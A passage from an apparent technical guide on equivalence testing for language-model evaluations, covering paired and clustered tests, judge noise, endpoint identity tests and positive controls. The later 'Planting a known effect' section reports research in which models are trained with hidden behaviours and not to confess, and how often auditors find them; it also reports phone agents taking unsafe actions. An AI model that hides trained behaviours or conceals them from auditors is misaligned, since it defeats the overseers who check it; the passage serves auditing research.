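*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) gives the right quantile for a true difference of zero. The same wrong quantile also appears in medicine, where the review article *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* uses it in an equivalence formula.

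The correction matters for GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 items. That meets the published count for a two-point margin, but at typical churn the power is only about 67%. The published counts are correct for a non-inferiority test.

The correction also means that showing equivalence within the margin takes more items than detecting a difference as large as the margin, the opposite of what Singh's paper says. Detecting a two-point difference on MMLU with an ordinary two-sided test takes 0.140 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.02², or about 2,750 items. Showing equivalence takes 2,164 items without the correction and 2,998 with it.

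The corrected counts are large enough only if compression does not lower accuracy at all. If the true loss on MMLU is half a point, the test needs about 3,900 items instead of 2,998.

### Churn matters more than difficulty

GPQA is harder than MMLU (the original models' median accuracy was 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU), yet it needs about a third as many items. The unpaired formula would give almost the same number of items for both benchmarks, because p(1 − p) is nearly the same at those two accuracies. Singh concludes that churn, not difficulty, determines how many items are needed.

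That follows from the formula, but the MMLU and GPQA figures don't show that the benchmarks differ by this much. Judging by the counts in Singh's tables, all the MMLU comparisons involve community compressions of models from 2023, and all the GPQA comparisons involve one vendor's later compressions of Llama 3.1. Median churn across all benchmarks was 13.7% in the first group and 4.8% in the second, almost the same as the figures for MMLU and GPQA. Within the vendor's models, which allow a fairer comparison, churn was 14.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 4.8% on GPQA. Churn therefore differs between benchmarks as well as between compression methods.

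Churn can vary just as much on a single benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Singh's median churn was 5.3%, which would need 1,145 items. Kübler and colleagues found 20.6% on the same benchmark for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, which would need about 4,400. A team should therefore measure churn on its own pair of models or plan for a high value, such as the 26% at the 75th percentile of Singh's MMLU comparisons, which would need about 5,550 items.

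### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong scores is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It uses only the items on which the models disagree. Count the losses, which only the original got right, and the gains, which only the compressed model got right. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

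(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example with 60 losses and 50 gains it is 0.9, so p is about 0.34.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided, exact version of McNemar's test to find damaged models. It calculates the exact probability that a fair coin would produce at least as many losses. When they used 8-bit numbers to store Llama 3.1 8B's attention cache and compute its attention, accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 items. This drop is 4.2 standard errors by the paired formula (p ≈ 0.00002), but only 1.8 by the unpaired one. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that this exact test has less power than the ordinary one, so it will miss somewhat more small losses.

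McNemar's test still has a null hypothesis of zero difference, so a non-significant result does not show equivalence. In one of Singh's comparisons, on 198 items, compression made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct, which gave a p-value of 1, the highest possible. But because 34% of the items switched between correct and wrong, the 90% interval extends almost seven points either way, so compression could have lowered accuracy by six points. Across Singh's data, McNemar's test found no significant difference in 1,317 comparisons, but 1,207 of those failed an equivalence test with a two-point margin.

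Because only disagreements affect the test, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to produce any. To find them, they ran the original model ten times with some randomness and looked for questions it always got right or always got wrong. Reducing MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 6,807 kept 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements with the 4-bit version. This saves money when looking for damage but is risky for showing equivalence. A two-point margin on the full test becomes 3.5 points on the reduced one, and the reduced test could miss a loss of up to three points if the 356 missing disagreements all went the same way.

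### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If compression makes a model misread a passage, it may lose several items at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. For a paired comparison, the team adds up the deviations d − d̄ within each group, where d̄ is the average of d over all items, and then squares the totals:

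SE = (1/m) × √[sum over groups of (sum of d − d̄ within the group)²].

Clustered standard errors add up the deviations of related items before squaring, so deviations in the same direction raise the standard error. For single models, Miller found clustered standard errors 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones on DROP and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. Paraphrases of the same question also need to be clustered, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions.

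A test with k items per group needs 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as many items as a test with independent items, where ρ is the correlation between values of d in the same group. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the equivalent correlation for single-model scores. It was about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. At that value, 100 problems from ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation was only about 0.04.

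The correlation should usually be lower for paired differences, because a passage's difficulty largely cancels out when it affects both models. Some correlation may remain, though, since a compression method that damages long-range memory would affect every question about a long passage. With ten items per group and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, a requirement of 2,998 items rises to about 5,700.

Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of groups. The 95% intervals that Qiu calculated by resampling whole groups contained the true score 85% of the time when the groups were ten templates, and 53% when they were two software projects. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier evaluations that cover more groups.

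The Python library *evalci* (2026) can handle the calculations for paired and clustered comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the method to more than two models.

### Asking each question several times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, which adds to the churn. If a model has probability x of getting an item right, two independent attempts disagree with probability 2x(1 − x). In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a model compared with itself would have 33% churn on average. The comparison would then need about 7,100 items to pass with a two-point margin.

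Averaging K answers per question from each model divides the variance from answer sampling by K. With ten answers per question, comparing the model with itself requires about 710 questions. The total number of answers is the same as with one answer per question, so repetition is most useful when new questions are scarce.

Asking each question more times can't remove differences in which questions each model finds hard. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and two models whose true success rates have a correlation of 0.5, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The equivalence margin falls from 13.9 points to 7.9, and no number of repetitions would bring it below 6.9.

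Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

The team should average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, since repeated answers to one question are not independent items. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness just to reduce noise, because this can change its accuracy. Even turning it off does not make the answers fully repeatable. When Kübler and colleagues did so and ran the same model twice, 1.3% of items still changed.

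### Benchmarks with few questions

Many newer benchmarks are too small for a narrow margin. With 12% churn and one answer per question, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified support a margin of about 4.5 points, and the 75 machine learning competitions in MLE-bench support a margin of about 12 points.

The normal approximation behind these figures also becomes unreliable in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals for a single model contained its true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired and clustered comparisons were also too narrow. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals instead.

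The approximation fails when two models agree on every item. The estimated churn is then zero, so the interval has no width and the models pass with any margin. An exact calculation avoids this. If compression lowered accuracy by two points, at least 2% of items would be losses, and the chance of seeing none in m independent items would be at most 0.98^m. This falls below 5% at 149 items, so a team needs perfect agreement on at least 149 independent items to rule out a two-point drop. Perfect agreement on the 15 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, rules out only drops of about 18 points or more.

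## Equal scores can hide changed behaviour

A compressed model can score exactly the same as the original while getting different questions right. When researchers say that a change made no difference, they may mean that it left any of four things the same. From strongest to weakest, these are:

- the function, meaning the probabilities the model calculates for every possible input
- the distribution of outputs, meaning how often the model produces each possible text in response to the prompts of interest
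- the individual answers, meaning which test questions the model gets right
- the average score.

If nothing changes at one level, nothing changes at the levels below it, unless the model picks its words at random. Such a model gives varying answers even when it hasn't changed, so only its chance of getting each question right has to stay the same.

### Changes that provably do nothing

Researchers can sometimes prove that a change leaves the function alone, and then they need no margin, training runs or test items. A good example is LayerNorm, a normalization layer in many transformers (the usual design for language models). It rescales x, the list of numbers that carries the model's working state. LayerNorm subtracts the average μ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ and adds a learned bias β:

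LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β.

The next layer multiplies its input by its own weights and adds a bias, so it can absorb γ and β. Let n be the value of a single entry after the division. If γ is 2 and β is 3, LayerNorm outputs 2n + 3. If the next layer multiplies by 5 and adds 1, the result is 5(2n + 3) + 1 = 10n + 16. An engineer can therefore delete γ and β and have the next layer multiply by 10 and add 16.

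The layers that come before LayerNorm can take over the centring, which is the subtraction of μ. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, use this to convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm, a simpler layer that skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Adding the same number to every entry of x has no effect on LayerNorm's output, because the centring removes it. In most large transformers, every part that reads x normalizes it first, so the average of x makes no difference to anything the model does. The conversion has three steps:

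1. Subtract the average from the list of numbers that enters the first block of the network.
2. Adjust the weights and biases of every layer that adds to x, so that what it adds always averages zero.
3. Replace each LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

After the first two steps, x always averages zero. Its standard deviation then equals its root mean square, so the replacement changes nothing. For example, LayerNorm (without γ and β) turns (1, 2, 6) into (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), while RMSNorm gives (0.27, 0.54, 1.62). If the earlier layers supply the centred version, (−2, −1, 3), both methods give (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The conversion cuts running time by 1% to 10%.

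The proof does not make the two layers interchangeable in general. Models such as LLaMA, which use ordinary RMSNorm, do not keep the average of x at zero, so putting LayerNorm into them could remove information they use. Baroni and colleagues also point out that an engineer cannot fold away the division by σ, because it is not linear. Removing the division changes the function, so the case for removing it has to rest on experiments.

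### Why rounding can still change the output

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models run in, cannot represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because 1.0016 and then 1.0027 both round down to 1. Folding one layer into another changes where the rounding happens, so the new model's outputs can differ slightly from the original's.

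These small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan's examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under different hardware settings, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so it chose a different word each time, and the rest of the two answers could diverge.

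Yuan and colleagues ran unchanged models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, these standard deviations fell to zero and 0.12 points.

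Users of a commercial service cannot control the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines, an AI company, which concludes that this variation in batch size is the main reason such services give different answers to the same request. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix that brings outputs at different precisions closer together without retraining the model, but the fix does not guarantee identical outputs.

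An engineer who has rewritten a model should check it against the original in high-precision arithmetic, which shrinks differences caused by rounding but not those caused by mistakes in the algebra. At ordinary precision, the engineer should compare any differences with those between runs of the original model on different hardware.

### Whether two endpoints serve the same model

Several companies may offer the same open model, each at its own endpoint, an address to which users send requests. Users can't inspect the weights, so they have to judge from the outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples could have come from the same distribution. The user sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The test then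 compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and measures similarity as the share of positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is

(similarity within the trusted answers) + (similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets).

Suppose two trusted answers match at 20% of positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers, but a trusted answer and an endpoint answer match at only 17%. The statistic is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.06. It would be close to zero if both sources had the same distribution. To get a p-value, the user can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give a statistic at least as large.

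In the summer of 2024, this test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same, so for the 20 endpoints that passed, the test only failed to detect a difference. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that identify machine-written text), but much less against a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Power was generally lower in the real audit, partly because Gao and colleagues let an endpoint pass if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version.

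This test cannot detect some differences, however many answers the user collects, because its statistic depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. The two models never give the same answer, but the expected value of the statistic is zero.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how large a change the test can miss by deleting varying shares of the weights in five models. With ten answers per prompt, the test was reliable only when at least half the weights were gone. The paper's own method compares the probabilities that some services report for the first token of an answer, and it was reliable even when about one weight in 1,000 was missing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*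 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets high sensitivity from text alone by finding prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied, so that a tiny change in the model can alter which one it outputs.

A more sensitive test makes a pass more informative, but it can also flag differences too small to matter, such as those from a change of GPU. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, reverse the null hypothesis, as TOST does for averages. Their null hypothesis is that two distributions are at least a distance θ apart, so rejecting it is evidence that they are closer. When θ is small, the version based on a normal approximation can declare equivalence too often. A bootstrap version controls this error better but has less power.

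The margin θ is hard to choose because the distance has no everyday meaning. In Gao's measurements, one company's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from the original, about as far from it as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, an entirely different model. A margin of 0.03 would therefore be much too wide for showing that an endpoint serves the right model. Liu and Gandy suggest calculating θ from the power the user wants, but that gives imprecise experiments wider margins, just as basing a margin on noise does.

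Even identical distributions can produce different answers. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes these tests from a stricter check, in which the auditor knows the random seed the service used to choose its words and can look for the same output.

### Different answers behind similar scores

Makers of compressed models usually report only average scores. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes also counting "flips", the measure called churn in the previous section.

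In Singh's survey of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, the median churn was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The median ratio of churn to net change within individual comparisons was 3.85. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two still differed on individual items. Median churn across the 145 was 7.2%, compared with the 1.3% that Kübler and colleagues found between repeat tests of one unchanged model.

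The ratio is five partly because many of Singh's comparisons involve small tests, with each MMLU subject counted separately. On a larger test, chance gains and losses cancel more completely, so the net change shrinks while churn stays about the same. If compression never affected true accuracy and churn were always 12%, the median net change would be about 2.2 points on a test with 110 questions and 0.2 points on one with 10,000. The ratio would therefore rise from about 5 to about 50.

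Churn alone does not show whether a model got better or worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the change in score as

change in score = churn × (2f − 1),

where f is the share of changed items that improved. With 10% churn, the score stays the same if f is 0.50 and falls by one point if f is 0.45.

Nikolić and colleagues also studied KL divergence, which measures how far a compressed model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. Across 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model, those with higher divergence tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero, although divergence still closely tracked churn. They conclude that divergence can't rank versions this close to the original. But with only 17 versions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly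 −0.5 to +0.5. The main analysis also selected these versions by choosing a cutoff below which the correlation was not significant, so the lack of significance is not independent evidence.

A score can also change when the model's output does not. In one of Singh's tests, a model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when only the rule for extracting the final answer from its text was changed.

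### Choosing between two compression methods

Two compressed versions of a model are often closer in score to each other than to the original, which makes it harder to tell which is better. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits. Both use a calibration sample, a set of texts run through the model to work out how to compress the weights. Singh drew five calibration samples from the same collection of web text, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and tested both methods with each sample on four models and two benchmarks. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the calibration sample.

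The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 74.28% on GSM8K when quantized with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ. But the GPTQ version alone was right on 9.1% of items, and the AWQ version alone on 8.5%. The 0.58-point gap was also much smaller than the variation within each method. GPTQ's score, for example, varied by 4.8 points depending on the calibration sample.

One method can still be reliably better on average despite these reversals. If two methods were equally good and each sample were equally likely to favor either, all five samples would favor the same method only once in 16 times, so a reversal somewhere among five samples is weak evidence about the averages. The averages were fairly stable. In 6 of the 8 combinations, the ranking changed in fewer than 5% of bootstrap resamples. However, someone who tried only one calibration sample could easily have picked the wrong method.

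As with training runs, a company choosing between two finished quantized models can ignore the variation between calibration samples, but a claim that GPTQ and AWQ are equivalent needs evidence from several samples.

### Effects that cancel between groups

An unchanged average can also hide a loss that falls entirely on one group of questions. Suppose a company tests a compressed model on 1,000 questions, 900 in English and 100 in Welsh.

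| Questions | Original model | Compressed model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 in English | 720 right (80%) | 729 right (81%) | +1 point |
| 100 in Welsh | 70 right (70%) | 61 right (61%) | −9 points |
| All 1,000 | 790 right (79%) | 790 right (79%) | 0 |

English speakers get a slightly better model and Welsh speakers a much worse one, but the overall score stays the same. Low churn would not rule this out, because 18 changed answers, or 1.8%, are enough to produce these results. With 12% churn and no net change, 60 answers would have gone from right to wrong. If all 60 were in Welsh, the Welsh score would have fallen from 70% to 10%.

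The company can look for such losses by testing each group separately, but small groups give imprecise results. With 12% churn within the group, 100 questions can show equivalence only to within about 10 points, so a nine-point loss would be inside the margin. The company would need about 2,570 Welsh questions for a two-point margin. It should also choose the groups in advance, because anyone who divides the results in enough ways will, by chance, find a group that seems to have lost accuracy.

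Researchers can make the same mistake when they ablate a component. If the component helps with long prompts and does equal harm on short ones, a test with a balanced mix of both will show no change when they switch it off.

### When the average is enough

For some purposes, only the average matters. If every wrong answer costs a company the same amount, the company is no worse off when compressing a model makes 50,000 right answers wrong and 50,000 wrong answers right. A strict limit on how many answers may change could make the company reject a better model, since raising accuracy from 70% to 80% requires at least 10% of answers to change.

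This reasoning works only when all errors are equally bad. A hospital can't offset a missed drug interaction with a corrected spelling mistake, and a customer whose software relies on a particular answer isn't helped if the model gets that answer wrong but improves on someone else's question. An unchanged average also isn't enough to show that a model does not use a component. If ablating the component makes 5% of the answers wrong and corrects another 5%, the score stays the same even though a tenth of the answers have changed.

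## Showing that the experiment could have detected an effect

A narrow interval around zero can also come from a broken experiment. If a team tries to ablate a component but a bug leaves it running, the team is comparing the model with itself, and the equivalence test will pass with almost any margin.

### Assay sensitivity and positive controls

*E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the FDA's edition of an international guideline, defines a drug trial's assay sensitivity as its ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial meant to show that a drug beats a placebo fails if it lacks assay sensitivity, so nobody concludes that the drug works. A non-inferiority trial without it can lead people to accept an ineffective drug, because two treatments also look alike when neither works in that trial.

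Established drugs for depression and anxiety often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so when a new antidepressant does as well as an old one, it may be that neither drug worked in that trial. Researchers can check for this by adding a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a working drug. The established drug is then a positive control, a condition with a known effect that is included to show that the experiment can detect one. To show that a drug does not cause a side effect, researchers should ordinarily include another drug known to cause it.

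A machine learning team can include a model it knows to be worse as a control. If the benchmark can't distinguish that model from the original, matching scores for the original and the changed model are little evidence that the change had no effect. A control tests only the steps it passes through. Putting wrong answers into the output file tests the scoring code, and running a weaker model also tests the benchmark. To test the ablation code, the team has to use it on a component it already knows matters.

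The FDA guideline also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to prevent errors that shrink differences. Errors that add random scatter make an equivalence test harder to pass because they widen the interval, but errors that pull the two averages together make it easier to pass.

### When the change has not taken effect

Software can ignore a setting or load the original weights instead of the compressed ones without any error message. The simplest check is to compare the next-token probabilities of the original and modified models. Unless the change provably does nothing, identical probabilities suggest that it never took effect. The team can then try a deliberately large version of the change, such as ablating a whole layer instead of one attention head, or storing weights in 2 bits instead of 8. If the score still doesn't change, something is wrong with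 the experiment.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, took this precaution when studying whether models that explain an answer reuse the information that led to it. Eftekharizadeh tried several kinds of cue and kept the one that changed the most answers, a sentence added to each question saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose the wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, so a weak cue is unlikely to explain any later null result. Eftekharizadeh also measured how far each edit moved the model's internal state, because edits set to the same nominal size moved it by different amounts.

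A large effect shows that the intervention works, but not that the experiment could detect a small effect. *SignalAudit-QD* (2026), which tests whether outside data such as patents improve forecasts of AI-related search queries, planted artificial signals of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 units and detected only the largest. A team testing for equivalence should therefore include a positive control whose effect is about as large as its equivalence margin.

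### When the score cannot move

Very easy and very hard tests both hide damage to a model. Suppose a change lowers a model's odds of answering each question correctly by 18%. On a test where the model scores 50%, its accuracy falls to 45%. On a test where it scores 98%, the same change lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, well inside a one-point margin. A model that scores 26% on four-option questions can lose only one point before it reaches the level of guessing. Singh chose a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over the 1-billion version, expecting the smaller model to score too near the floor on GSM8K. Running a slightly weaker model on the same test shows whether the test can detect a loss.

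The outcome measure can also be too coarse to detect an effect. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight AI agents that operate phones, at moments when the next tap could do harm, such as a request for payment. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action 10.4% of the time and AutoGLM 9B 9.5% of the time, so a test that counted only unsafe actions would show a difference of less than one percentage point. Counting safe actions and failures separately shows a much larger difference. Gemini took the safe action 62.0% of the time and AutoGLM only 19.0%. In the remaining 71.5% of cases, AutoGLM did nothing useful, for example tapping somewhere irrelevant, so it could become more dangerous as it gets better at using a phone.

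Generated text can also be too coarse a measure. Under greedy decoding, an edit may shift every token's probability without changing the text, as long as the most probable token at each step stays the same. Eftekharizadeh therefore bases equivalence claims on the probabilities and does not count an effect of exactly zero on the text as evidence of equivalence.

### When the measurement is noisy

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to mark answers right or wrong. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a model's true accuracy is x, the judge will report

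y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x).

Subtracting the reported scores of two models gives the formula in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025):

reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

A judge that mislabels 20% of answers at random has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. It multiplies every difference in accuracy by 0.6, the gap between those rates, so a true loss of 5 points shrinks to 3.

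The models are not equivalent at a margin of ±4 points, but they may still pass an equivalence test that uses the judge's scores. The table shows how often this would happen if the models' true churn is 12% and the judge's mistakes are independent.

| Test items | Accurate judge | Judge that mislabels 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 10,000 | < 0.1% | 51% |
| 50,000 | < 0.1% | 98% |

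The judge's mistakes also triple the apparent churn, to 36%, which is why small tests seldom pass. Adding items averages out that scatter but doesn't reduce the shrinkage, so a larger test is more likely to give the wrong verdict. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, likewise finds that ignoring random mislabeling can make a test against a fixed threshold too lenient.

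If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can either divide the reported difference by 0.6 or shrink the margin to 2.4 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from answers that people have also marked. Either correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that judges' error rates often change with the agent they assess. Three judges assessed code fixes from 35 agents on 250 programming tasks, with software tests as the reference. The judges more readily accepted failed fixes from stronger agents. When Li corrected a new agent version's score using error rates measured on the old version, the average error in the comparison between the two versions rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

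When a judge makes more errors on one system than on the other, those errors can hide a difference between them, exaggerate it or reverse it. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 9.0 points better than GPT-4o, but one judge's scores put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. In 27 of 90 comparisons between web agents, expert labels showed a significant difference but the automatic judges' scores did not. Li recommends checking a sample of current outputs from both versions against trusted labels.

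Simple scoring rules can cause the same trouble. In Singh's GSM8K example, described earlier, the evaluation program's strict answer filter gave a score of 23%, and its lenient filter gave the same outputs 57%. The strict filter rejected 617 of the 1,000 outputs, but 336 of those were correct under a more lenient rule. The model often wrote a dollar sign before the number, which the strict filter did not allow.

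If the lenient score is right, the strict filter accepts only about 41% of correct answers. If the filter treated both models alike, it would shrink a true 5-point difference to about 2 points. A changed model that happened to write fewer dollar signs would appear to improve. Reading a few dozen rejected answers would probably have revealed the problem.

### Tuning, scale and training time

Poor tuning can hide a real effect. Suppose removing a component lowers a model's score by two points, but the team's learning rate happens to suit the model without the component and lowers the original model's score by two points as well. The scores will match. Drug trials have a similar problem when one group receives too low a dose. Carmichael's probes, described earlier, performed equivalently with matched settings, but tuning gave the neural networks an advantage larger than the margin.

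The team should give both versions the same tuning budget and check that the best settings lie inside the range it searched. It should also compare its baseline with published scores, because a weak baseline makes any alternative look good. Using one fixed training recipe for both versions can make the comparison unfair, because the recipe may suit only one of them.

An effect may also appear only in larger models or after longer training. In a trial of painkillers, measuring pain early favors the faster drug, and measuring it late may favor the other. A machine learning team can plot the difference against training time and model size. If the intervention lowers scores by 0.1, 0.3 and then 0.5 points as the models get larger, every size tested stays within a one-point margin, but the trend is a reason to expect that some larger model would exceed it. A useful positive control is a change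 that other researchers have found to matter only at large scale. If the team's small models don't show that effect, experiments on them may miss others like it.

### Planting a known effect

Researchers who search a model for hidden problems can measure their method's sensitivity by planting a problem in the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. They confirmed that every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original model did, because otherwise a search might have failed only because there was nothing to find.

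An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Using only ordinary chat, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of investigations, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. So when this method finds no problem in a model, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

Repeating the same investigation may not help much, because some behaviors are consistently harder to find. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Other tools revealed that opposition in 15 of 16 attempts.

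These detection rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse an ordinary model, because it always had to make ten guesses. A sensitivity check also needs cases with nothing planted. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) included cases with and without a planted signal when comparing tests for information that a model's internal activity holds but its outputs lack. On one image model, a test flagged 16 of 20 datasets that contained the signal, but also 11 of 20 that contained only noise. Another flagged 11 of 20 with the signal and none without it. A third flagged none of either kind, so a null result from it would be almost no evidence that a signal of that size is absent.

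### Effects unlike the planted one

A positive control shows sensitivity only to effects like the one it contains. In *AuditBench*, the average detection rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, so even the lower figure could be too optimistic for real problems.

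Sensitivity also varies between models. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) checked an ablation test on two sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. In two experiments on the 160-million-parameter version, the controls gave the expected results and the test detected 90% of the directions it should have found. In two experiments on the 410-million version, ablating the control directions often had the wrong effect, so the controls could not validate the test there. The 90% detection rate on the smaller model therefore can't be used to support a null result on the larger one.

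A successful positive control does not replace a power calculation. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) looked for a physiological effect in individual people, with 30 trials each. The positive controls passed and the analysis found no effect, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials were too few to detect any plausible effect. The study has stronger evidence from another check, in which cleaning the recordings made a known effect clearer but did not increase the effect under study.

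The choice of control matters especially for ablations, because an experiment that detects the loss of an irreplaceable component may still miss the contribution of one whose loss other parts of the network can compensate for.

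## Null results on normalization and architecture changes

Nearly all large transformers contain normalization layers, yet several teams have reported that models do about as well without them. Other researchers have tested dozens of proposed improvements to the transformer and concluded that most don't help. Few of these experiments had enough training runs to establish equivalence.

### What normalization layers do

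A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to it. The numbers can grow large, and by different amounts for different tokens, which makes training unstable. LayerNorm prevents this by dividing each list by its standard deviation, so that every list reaches the next layer at the same scale. For example, the lists (−2, −1, 3) and (−200, −100, 300) become identical. Because each token has its own divisor, the division is the only part of LayerNorm that engineers can't fold into neighboring layers.

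Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in three trained networks. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part, and LayerNorm squashed the extreme ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that normalization is important because of this squashing.

### Removing the division from GPT-2

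Baroni and colleagues replaced each token's standard deviation with one fixed number, the average at the time of the replacement. Doing this throughout the network at once ruins the model beyond repair, so they did it in one place at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they made 145 replacements between steps 50 and 722 of an 800-step run. The loss usually jumped after a replacement, and further training brought it back down. They also added a penalty that pushed the standard deviations of different tokens closer together, so that one fixed number would suit them all.

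As a control, they fine-tuned each original model for the same number of steps without removing anything. The table gives the losses on OpenWebText in nats.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Division removed | Removed minus control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
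| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

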